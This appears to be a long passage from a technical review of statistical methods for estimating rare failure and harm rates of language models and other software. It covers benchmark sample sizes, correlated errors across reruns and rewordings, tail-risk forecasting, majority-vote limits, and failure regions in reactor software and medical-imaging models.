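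[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely cited list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p = 1%, a clean run cuts the odds by a factor of about 14. If p = 0.1%, the odds fall by less than a quarter, and a model with that harm rate would pass 59% of the time.

If the higher rate, p, is 1%, it should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so finding only one still favours the lower rate. If p is 0.1%, finding one favours the higher rate more strongly than finding none favours the lower rate.

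To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and about 300,000 if it is 0.001%. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms, and that developers should support claims about the rarest ones with other evidence rather than longer lists. The sample sizes above assume independent prompts. A positive ρ makes a clean result more likely at a given harm rate, so lists built from templates need to be longer.

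Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials if they count the trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts when p is 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never publish how often their methods succeed against a model known to be unsafe.

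The choice of unit also matters for the Claude 2 test, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew at least one harmful response in five tries. The number of harmful responses wasn't reported, but it must be between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses. If no prompt had drawn a harmful response, treating all 1,640 responses as independent would have given an upper bound of 0.18%, while counting prompts would have given 0.9%. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, reports only that the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses, which isn't enough to calculate a bound without the counts.

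### Types missed by chance and types missing from the list

The reviewer who opens 20 folders misses failing templates only by chance. If the list she samples from omits some inputs, however, her estimates are wrong even on average. Suppose the insurer also accepts claims through a phone app, and the model's summaries of those claims go into the claims file without being logged. They make up 2% of October's summaries, and the model gets every one of them wrong. If the error rate in the log is 3%, the rate for all summaries is 0.98 × 3% + 2%, or about 4.9%. Random samples from the log will average 3% whatever their size, so a larger sample narrows the interval around 3% without bringing the estimate closer to 4.9%.

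The reviewer can't detect this problem from the sample. Correcting for clustering doesn't help, because the correction uses only similarities among outputs she could have sampled. She needs information from elsewhere, such as the provider's invoice, which would show more model calls than the log has entries.

Benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because each is a list that someone wrote. Kaur points out that a clean result on a list places no limit on the harm rate in traffic unless the tester assumes something about how the list relates to the traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another and about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble actual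 attacks.

The Good–Turing method estimates how much traffic comes from types that are on the list but missing from the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample that belongs to types seen exactly once. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and reports that biologists now use the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

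Suppose ten random letters follow templates A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F. Templates D, E and F each appear only once, so about 3/10 of the traffic probably follows templates that the reviewer hasn't seen. This is because, if each letter is set aside in turn, its template is missing from the other nine in three cases out of ten. Strictly, this describes a sample of nine letters rather than ten, but the resulting bias is small, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size.

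A random sample of 400 letters from the insurer's 200 templates would include about 54 templates exactly once and miss about 27. The estimate of the missed templates' share of the traffic is 54/400, or 13.5%, which matches their actual share. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same estimator to the facts in a model's training data.

The Good–Turing estimate works only for random draws. In the folder sample, every template appears 20 times and none appears once, so the formula gives zero for the share of traffic that follows unseen templates, when the true share is 90%. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the model fails on unseen templates. The reviewer might use it to decide whether the templates she has seen cover enough of the traffic for a test set, or whether she should look for more.

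### Forecasts from near misses

A clean sample can contain inputs on which the model almost failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast how bad the worst inputs will be in a much larger deployment. They replace the pass-or-fail verdict on each test input with its failure probability, p(x), which can be tiny without being zero. They then convert it to a score,

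ψ = −log(−log p(x))

and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. Finally, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer inputs.

A straight line on this plot means that −log p(x) for the worst input shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the worst input in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p(x) has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the forecast failure probability for the worst input in 100,000 is about 1.7%.

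The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, that the line stays straight, and that the test is large enough for its highest scores to represent the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

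For most of these tests, p(x) was the probability of one specific sentence containing the instructions, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked each for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Later tests have had mixed results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, using eleven models and only 44 test prompts at a time. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. With 5,000 test prompts and a different set of scores, the forecasts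 were too high on average for four of the five scores. Some of those scores may level off near a ceiling that the straight line overshoots, but the paper's checks did not settle this.

Schwarzer and Niekum also explain how a rare kind of input can defeat the forecast. If a kind makes up a share ε of the traffic, the chance that a test of M inputs misses it while a deployment of N inputs includes it is

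(1 − ε)ᴹ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

With ε = 0.1%, M = 300 and N = 10,000, this is 74%. The line then describes only the common inputs, and if their scores carry little information about the rare kind, no other forecasting method could do much better from the same sample. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst cases follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

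Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable test in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate p(x) for any harmful answer, not just one chosen sentence, by sampling from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often and reweighting the results. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 original queries and was split at random, so almost every original had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method works on new wordings, but not that it works on kinds of request missing from the sample.

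Other researchers search for rare failures and keep track of how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a small probability into a chain of larger ones. For example, they might find the longest 10% of a model's answers, generate more prompts like those that produced them, take the longest 10% again, and so on. Four such steps reach a one-in-10,000 event. The method took as few as 200 evaluations, but its probabilities apply to prompts generated by a mathematical procedure, and the researchers caution against reading them as rates in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that some estimators often returned zero, while one that avoided zeros overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

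## Experiments that repeat or reword the same input

The reviewer with 300 clean letters could claim a bound of 1% or 9.5% depending on ρ, and she couldn't determine ρ from her sample. Researchers can measure one kind of ρ by running a model several times on the same input and seeing how often the verdict changes. They can also reword the input or the instructions and see whether the same mistakes return.

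### Ten ratings of the same answer

Zhang and Martinez at Google asked seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether answers to reasoning problems agreed with reference answers. Human annotators had already decided each case. Each model rated 250 answers ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, which produced 52,500 judgments in total.

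On the 150 answers from a balanced set, about half of them right, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 for every combination of model and prompt. Ten ratings of an answer were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Across the whole experiment, treating the ten as independent would typically have made the reported standard error 2.7 times too small. Doubling the number of ratings would hardly have helped. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, it would have raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

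Larger models were not clearly more or less repetitive. Under the standard prompt, ρ was 0.89 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.50 for one with 1.7 billion, and 0.88 for one with 26 billion. The models also rated the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5. For four of the six models that could be compared, these ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variance, so they would be a poor guide to which items a model repeatedly gets wrong.

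These values are in the same range as the 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found for a typical model on programming problems, although the values aren't quite the ρ of an overall error rate.

### How assumed independence hides errors

People often collect repeated ratings because they have no human labels and hope to estimate the judge's error rates from the ratings alone. The usual tool is a latent class model, which treats each item's true label as unknown and estimates the share of good items, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate that best explain the rating counts. The standard version assumes that ratings of the same item are independent given its true label.

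Suppose a judge rates each answer ten times and, on each pass, wrongly accepts 15% of bad answers. If its ratings were independent, a bad answer would typically be accepted once or twice, and the chance of it being accepted all ten times would be 0.15¹⁰, about 6 in a billion. But if the judge accepts the same 15% of bad answers on every pass and always rejects the rest, then 15% of bad answers are accepted all ten times. The fitted model assumes independence, under which this would almost never happen to a bad answer, so it classifies these answers as good and estimates the judge's error rates as close to zero.

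With the real ratings, the estimated sum of the two error rates was too low in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set, typically by 0.31. (On a balanced set, this sum is twice the ordinary error rate.) None of the 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value, as judged by the human labels. Correlation biased these estimates downwards every time. When a reviewer checks outputs herself, correlation between them makes her standard error too small but needn't bias her estimate. More ratings per item don't remove the bias. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and a true sum of 0.25, the estimate was too low by about 0.22 whether each item had three ratings or twenty.

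Zhang and Martinez propose replacing the independence assumption with a beta-binomial model, the same model that gave a bound for clean templates in the previous section. It adds ρ as one more quantity to estimate. On the balanced set, the new 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value 90% of the time. But their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the old ones, which is too wide to be very useful.

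On a harder set of 100 answers, coverage fell to 57%. Most of the misses came from seven cases in which the judge had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Ratings alone can't reveal this, because a judge that favors wrong answers produces the same counts as a good judge rating the opposite mix of right and wrong answers. The correction also weakens as ρ rises. In simulations with ten ratings per item, it understated the sum of 0.25 by about 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by 0.19 when ρ was 0.9. Many of the measured correlations were about that high.

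A few human labels improved the estimate much more than the extra ratings did. When the judge was more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones, revealing the truth for 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 0.122 to 0.027. The researchers chose the labelled items so that right and wrong answers appeared in about the correct proportions, so a random 10% would have helped somewhat less. Even so, an afternoon of checking answers by hand is probably more useful than another ten runs.

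### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many models now write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning changes how errors repeat. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are useful for this test because their reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Comparing different models would not settle the question, since they differ in too many other ways. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models, eight times on each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, which produced 74,944 answers.

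Althoubi's measure, the collision index, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, and the wrong ones are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of wrong answers, and 3 × 2 = 6 of them match, so C is 0.3. C would be 1 if all five were 12, and 0 if all five were different.

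With reasoning on, the average index rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on each of five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and its number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. The index still rose, from 0.65 to 0.77, on a science test with four options per question, where reasoning can't reduce the number of available answers.

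Several of the ten differences could individually be due to chance, so their consistent direction is better evidence, although they aren't fully independent because they come from only two pairs of models. Selection could also contribute to the differences, because a model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it still misses may be those with a single tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes had got wrong at least twice. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to use, and the tenth was excluded because it had too few.

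Reasoning also reduced the number of problems where the distribution of wrong answers can affect a majority vote. If most of the eight answers are right, the vote is right regardless. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors of a single answer, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

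Matching wrong answers leave the error rate itself unchanged, but they make errors harder to find or fix by asking again.

### Why agreement understates the error rate

Suppose someone with no answer key runs each question ten times, treats the most common answer as correct, and reports the share of runs that depart from it as the error rate. The result can't be too high, and it will usually be too low. The most common answer is, by definition, at least as common as the correct one. If qₐ(x) is the probability that the model gives answer a on input x, then

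1 − maxₐ qₐ(x) ≤ 1 − q_correct(x) = p(x)

The share of runs that depart from the most common answer equals the failure probability only when no wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Otherwise, it is lower. This assumes that each question has one correct answer and that different wordings of an answer count as the same.

If a model gets three yes-or-no questions wrong 10%, 60% and 100% of the time, its average error rate is 57%. Over many runs, 10%, 40% and 0% of its answers differ from the majority answer, so an estimate based on disagreement would be 17%. The question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to that estimate.

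Tan, Sun and colleagues studied self-consistent errors like this one in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), which Althoubi summarizes. They counted an error as self-consistent only if fifteen answers drawn for the same question were all wrong and all meant the same thing as the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. The researchers then tested a detector called semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between answers. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, since the detector looks for variation in meaning and these answers have none, so the more important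 finding is how common such errors are.

Wrong answers that recur across runs seem to be common on hard questions. Ding (2026), also in Althoubi's summary, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was wrong 48% of the time on a graduate-level science test even when more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed. The 48% is approximate because the runs came from students on a course and nobody logged the exact model versions. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement depended on the position of the options rather than their content. Ordinary repeated runs keep the options in the same order and would not have revealed this.

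Agreement can still be a good way to rank answers. In Althoubi's tests of the two Qwen3 models, it separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other benchmarks. The insurer's reviewer could sensibly use agreement to decide which summaries to read first, but not to report how many are wrong.

Majority voting has the same weakness when people use it to remove errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict how real survey respondents voted in three US presidential elections. The models were right about roughly 85% of individuals, but their predicted vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Taking the majority of several runs did not reduce these group errors, because a model that misjudges a kind of voter tends to do so on every run.

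The vote can miss the right answer even when the model sometimes produces it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan chains of software tools for disaster response, and sampled more than 30 plans per task with the simplest method. On 10–19% of the 183 tasks, depending on the model and the method, a correct plan was among the samples but lost the vote. In one series of runs, the number of tasks with at least one correct plan rose from 107 to 159 as the researchers sampled more plans, but from the fourth plan onwards the vote chose correctly on only 124 to 129 tasks. Althoubi found no significant improvement from weighting votes by the model's confidence in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

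### Two models on the same questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed millions of graded answers and found that randomness between runs usually outweighs differences between questions. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from runs was about twice that from questions. This appears to conflict with Zhang and Martinez's results, because one would expect the reverse if errors repeat as strongly as they found.

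The two findings concern different quantities. Wang measured the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. The random variation between runs is independent in the two models, so the variance from each adds to the variance of the difference.

Suppose two models have the same error rate p and the same ρ, and let r be the correlation between their failure probabilities across questions. With one run of each model per question, the variance of the difference in scores on a question is

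2ρ(1 − r)p(1 − p) + 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

The term containing r comes from differences between questions, and the rest comes from randomness between runs. The randomness between runs contributes more when r exceeds 2 − 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.8, so that each model's errors repeat strongly, that threshold is 0.75. For models trained on similar data, r may well be that high.

Wang's data contain both patterns. A beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is now a model's average accuracy, fits the spread of accuracy across questions well. For a single model, that distribution implies a ρ of 0.5, so rerunning one question any number of times gives no more information than two independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.75 between the two models makes the standard error from runs twice the one from questions. Wang also found that as models improve, questions tend to split more sharply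 into easy and impossible ones, which would push ρ above 0.5.

Exceptions include a test of code understanding, where randomness between runs caused most of the variation at a temperature of 0.8. Differences between questions caused most of it at 0.2, where models choose their words less randomly.

Running each question many times can therefore help a developer a lot when comparing this week's model with last week's on a fixed set of questions, but repeated runs do little for the insurer, which wants one model's error rate on its letters.

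### Errors shared through one prompt

Reruns leave the wording of the prompt unchanged, so they can't show how much of the error rate is due to that wording. Suppose that each reasonable wording of the instructions shifts the error rate on all inputs by some amount, and that these shifts have a standard deviation of σ_w across wordings. A tester picks one wording and checks n random outputs. As an estimate of the error rate over all such wordings, her result has a variance of about

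σ_w² + p(1 − p)/n

Checking more outputs shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by n. Shrinking the other part requires more wordings, and with V wordings it becomes σ_w²/V.

The table shows the effect for an error rate of 3% if wordings typically shift it by one percentage point.

| Outputs checked, all with one wording | Textbook standard error (points) | Actual standard error (points) | Coverage of the textbook 95% interval |
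| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.85 | 1.31 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 39% |
| 40,000 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 13% |

The interval gets worse as the sample grows, because it narrows around the error rate for one wording and excludes the rate across wordings in general. The effective sample size of 40,000 outputs under one wording is fewer than 300 independent outputs.

The extra variance from prompt wording matters to a buyer who reads a published benchmark score and then writes her own prompt, because her error rate may differ from the one measured under the benchmark's prompt. It doesn't apply to the insurer's error rate for October, because the insurer uses the same prompt all month.

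*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this formula to cover temperature and the choice of grading model. In simulations, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the number of items grew. Messing then estimated the same quantities on real tests. Ordinary intervals had 80% coverage for a safety test with 141 items and 49% for ratings of political ideology. Intervals that included the sources of error that ordinary intervals omit reached 93% on both.

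In the safety test, wording accounted for less than 5% of the variance, while disagreement between grading models about particular answers accounted for 44%. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, Messing attributes 0.5% of the variance to wording and 43.4% to differences between questions. Wording can still contribute more than the choice of questions to the variance of the overall score, because the variance from questions is divided by the number of questions, while the variance from wording isn't divided by anything if there is only one prompt. With 200 questions, 43.4 shrinks to about 0.2, which is less than half the contribution from wording if the whole 0.5 consists of shifts that affect all questions together. Messing's prompts were also paraphrases written by one language model, which are probably more alike than prompts written by different people, so the figures for wording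 are best read as minimums.

### How far results change with the wording

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested small models under 32 prompt configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either no examples or two solved examples. On ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice questions, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples but lost by 16.6 points with two examples.

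The researchers found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models on four benchmarks. In 15 of them, averaging over the two settings would have put one model ahead. Many of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, and its drop on this benchmark disappeared when the researchers presented the two examples as earlier turns in a chat. These models are small and old, and current ones may be much steadier. But a formatting choice that a test report might not mention was enough to change which model scored higher.

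Li and Ni also measured how well a single configuration identifies the hard questions. They use reliability, the share of the differences between questions that would reappear under another wording and option order. This measure is similar to ρ but uses rewordings instead of reruns. It was at most 0.65 for every model, so new wordings can add more information than most of the reruns in Zhang and Martinez's experiment could, but still only a little. If errors on any two versions of a question have a correlation of 0.65, sixteen versions give about as much information as 1.5 independent questions.

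Some developers vary the wording of a prompt so that a model's attempts contain different mistakes, which a vote can then remove. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using eight attempts per problem. When every attempt used the same prompt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of prompts, which suggested strategies such as working backwards or starting with small cases, it solved 40, 40 and 38. Scores with the single prompt varied by about 1.7 from run to run, so the results rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

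Nitarach's explanation is that the attempts were already uncorrelated. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation within each problem, which came out negative in all 19 cases where it could be calculated. But the formula compares the attempts on a problem with the success rate on that same problem. If N attempts include at least one success and one failure, simple algebra shows that the result is always

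−1/(N − 1)

That gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, exactly the values Nitarach reports, and any model would produce the same values. The calculation also has to leave out problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, which are the problems where outcomes repeat most. The experiment therefore doesn't show that errors were independent. The varied prompts may have failed because the model made the same mistakes with all of them, or because the new strategies were weaker, as they seemed to be when Nitarach tested them separately.

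### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) combines repetition with rewording in a test of questions that people find easy. It has 544 prompts, written in families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

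Clustered failures would make the gap smaller, so the gap is not a sign of clustering. If a model gets each of four answers right with a probability of 97% and its failures are independent, it gets all four right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. If its failures always came in fours, it would get all four right 97% of the time. The observed 85.8% is slightly below the figure for independent failures. All five models also succeeded at least once in every family.

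This is compatible with a model giving consistent results when the same prompt is repeated. It might fail every time on one picture of mugs and succeed every time on the other three. The failures were also spread very unevenly across subjects, with 73% of the wrong answers involving visual perception. So errors can be scattered within families of similar questions and still be concentrated in one broad type of input.

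The exam's error rates are almost certainly higher than a random selection of easy questions would have produced. The researchers built the families from questions that some model had already got wrong, and they favoured those on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising.

### The mix of inputs in use

Repeating or rewording inputs doesn't show how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose the insurer tests its model on 50 typed letters and 50 handwritten ones, running each a thousand times. The model fails on 60% of runs for every handwritten letter and never fails on a typed one. The error rate on the test is 30%, with almost no uncertainty from the model's randomness. But if 2% of the letters that arrive in October are handwritten, the error rate for that month is 1.2%.

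ρ changes with the mix too. In the test it is 0.43, and in October's traffic it is 0.60, although the model and the failure probability of each kind of letter are the same. A value measured in a laboratory can therefore be wrong for the insurer even if the insurer uses the same model and prompt. Zhang and Martinez caution that their own correlations may not carry over to other tasks or models.

Inputs that the test leaves out, like the insurer's unlogged phone claims, are a worse problem. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test without coded hate speech. Its intervals can account for prompts, graders and temperature and still not reflect how the model handles coded hate speech. The insurer would have to count the handwritten letters in its post to get from 30% to 1.2%, but to learn about kinds of letter nobody thought to test, it would have to examine where the model fails in use.

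## Studies that map where a system fails

Long before language models existed, engineers were mapping where conventional programs fail. The inputs to these programs are often just a few numbers, such as a temperature and a pressure, so a tester can run a program on a fine grid of combinations and mark the ones that give a wrong output. The failing inputs tend to form patches rather than being scattered. *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008) cites three studies that found this independently. Ammann and Knight (1988) scanned programs that decide whether to launch a missile, and called the failure regions "locally continuous" at the resolution they used. Finelli (1991) found similar clustering in experiments for NASA, and Bishop (1993) found it in software for nuclear reactors.

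### Failure regions in reactor software

Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied two programs that decide when to shut down a reactor. For each defect, Bishop started from an input that caused a failure and plotted 15 two-dimensional slices around it, varying two input variables at a time and holding the rest fixed. For all 30 defects, the inputs that caused failures formed contiguous regions, though many were angular or elongated. Developers had caught many of these defects before the programs were finished, so the regions were probably larger than those of defects that survive into finished software.

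Bishop also explains why failures form regions. A typical mistake, such as a wrong table entry or a misplaced boundary, affects a continuous range of some intermediate value. Suppose the program works out reactor power from several sensor readings, then miscalculates whenever that power falls in a certain range. Every combination of readings that gives a power in that range fails, and these combinations form a band across the input space. Llama's errors on months past December are similar, because many different questions lead to the same faulty step.

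One defect caused a failure on only 1 in 10,000 random inputs, yet some of its plots were completely black, meaning that every point failed. The defect depended on one or two input variables, and those plots held them at values that triggered it, so changing the other variables made no difference. Similarly, if the insurer's model can't read handwriting, a reviewer could change every name and amount in a handwritten letter and still get a bad summary.

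In a real reactor, the readings change little from one cycle of the program to the next. Bishop simulated this with a random walk, in which every input moves by a small random step each cycle. The overall failure rate was about the same as with independent random inputs, but the failures came in bursts separated by long gaps.

In one simulation, an artificial defect filled 10% of the input space, and the inputs followed a random walk with steps of at most 3% of the input range. With independent inputs, the program would average about ten correct cycles between failures. With the random walk, the average wait for the next failure was more than 100 cycles just after a recovery and more than 1,000 after 100 correct cycles in a row, and it eventually levelled off above 5,000. The wait grows because each correct cycle makes it more likely that the inputs have drifted away from the defect.

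In the long run, a failure can only start from a thin layer around the defect, about one step thick. Bishop derives an approximate rule for the average wait,

wait ∝ 1/(A × s²)

where A is the defect's surface area and s is the size of a step. Halving the step therefore makes the wait about four times as long. A tester who watched 1,000 consecutive cycles could easily see no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% for a program that fails on 10% of its inputs. A thousand independent inputs would produce about 100 failures. The consecutive cycles are a cluster, just like summaries from one folder.

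About half of the original defects corrupted values that the program carried over from one cycle to the next, so one failure could affect the next cycle even when the inputs were independent.

Testers can also exploit failure regions. In the method that Chen, Kuo and Liu set out to improve, the tester generates ten random candidates for each new test and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. When failures are contiguous, this usually finds the first failure sooner than random testing. But it selects inputs near the edges of the range more often, so the share of tests that fail is not an estimate of the error rate.

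### The difficulty function

Some inputs are hard for almost any program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains how Eckhardt and Lee used this idea in 1985 to show why programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, θ(x), is the chance that a program fails on input x if it is picked at random from all those that people might write for the job. For flight control software, θ(x) might be high for a landing in wind shear and low for level flight in calm air.

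Suppose two teams work independently. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var[θ(x)]

so two programs fail together more often than independence would predict, unless every input is equally difficult. If programs fail 20% of the time on the hardest tenth of inputs and 1% of the time on the rest, the average failure rate is 2.9%. Two independent programs would both fail on 0.08% of inputs if difficulty were constant, but here they both fail on 0.41%, about five times as many.

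Eckhardt and Lee's result is about separately written programs, but the same algebra applies to repeated runs of one model if p(x) replaces θ(x) and the random seed replaces the choice of program. With the same numbers, ρ would be about 0.12.

The values of θ(x) don't carry over to a single model's p(x). An input that only 1% of programs get wrong has a θ(x) of 0.01, but a conventional program in that 1% will normally fail on it every time. A language model can likewise have a p(x) near 1 on an input that people and other models usually get right. The general difficulty of an input is therefore only a rough guide to whether a particular model will fail on it.

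Littlewood and colleagues apply the same reasoning to repeated searches for faults in a single program. Suppose a test procedure has a 10% chance of missing each fault in one half of the faults and a 90% chance of missing each fault in the other half. One search misses 50% of faults on average. Two searches miss 41%, rather than the 25% they would miss if every fault were equally hard to find, because the faults that survive the first search are mostly the ones the procedure is bad at finding. A different procedure may do much better on those faults, and two procedures with opposite weaknesses can together miss fewer than 25%.

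### Hidden groups in medical images

An x-ray has too many pixels for anyone to test every combination of their values, and a neural network has no single line of code that puts a boundary in the wrong place. Researchers who study learned models therefore usually take outputs that someone has already checked and look for groups of similar inputs on which the model fails.

The best-known early examples come from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used the term hidden stratification for unrecognized groups of cases within a labelled category. One model in the study detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 91.1% of those in the cervical part of the hip and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 cases, but these figures imply that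 they were about 7 of the roughly 12 fractures the model missed. That share is very uncertain because there were so few misses.

The most worrying example was a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest x-rays. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and found that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The chance that it would score a random x-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without was 0.77 for cases with no drain and 0.94 for cases with one, compared with 0.87 overall.

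A simple clustering program found some of these groups automatically. It sorted the x-rays of collapsed lungs using the numbers in the network's last layer. Drains appeared in 17% of the x-rays in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. But on a set of bone x-rays, the program failed to separate the groups the researchers already knew about.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures often don't correspond to the metadata developers have, such as a patient's age or the hospital's name. Clustering a model's internal values can also miss failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant features of an image, so a feature that causes errors may barely affect the values being clustered.

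### How one search method works

In this research, a slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute, and slice discovery is the search for slices where a model fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a slice discovery method that later work often uses for comparison. Its example is a model that detects birds in photographs. Most birds in the training photographs appear against the sky, so the model sometimes reports a bird in an empty sky.

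Domino first turns each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It uses a separate network trained on pictures and their captions, so that similar scenes get similar vectors. The network can also turn a phrase such as "blue sky" into a vector in the same space.

Next, Domino sorts the photographs into groups. It assumes that each group j has a typical region of vectors z, a typical true label y and a typical prediction ŷ, and it searches for the groups that make the data most probable. The fit of a photograph to group j is proportional to

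P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

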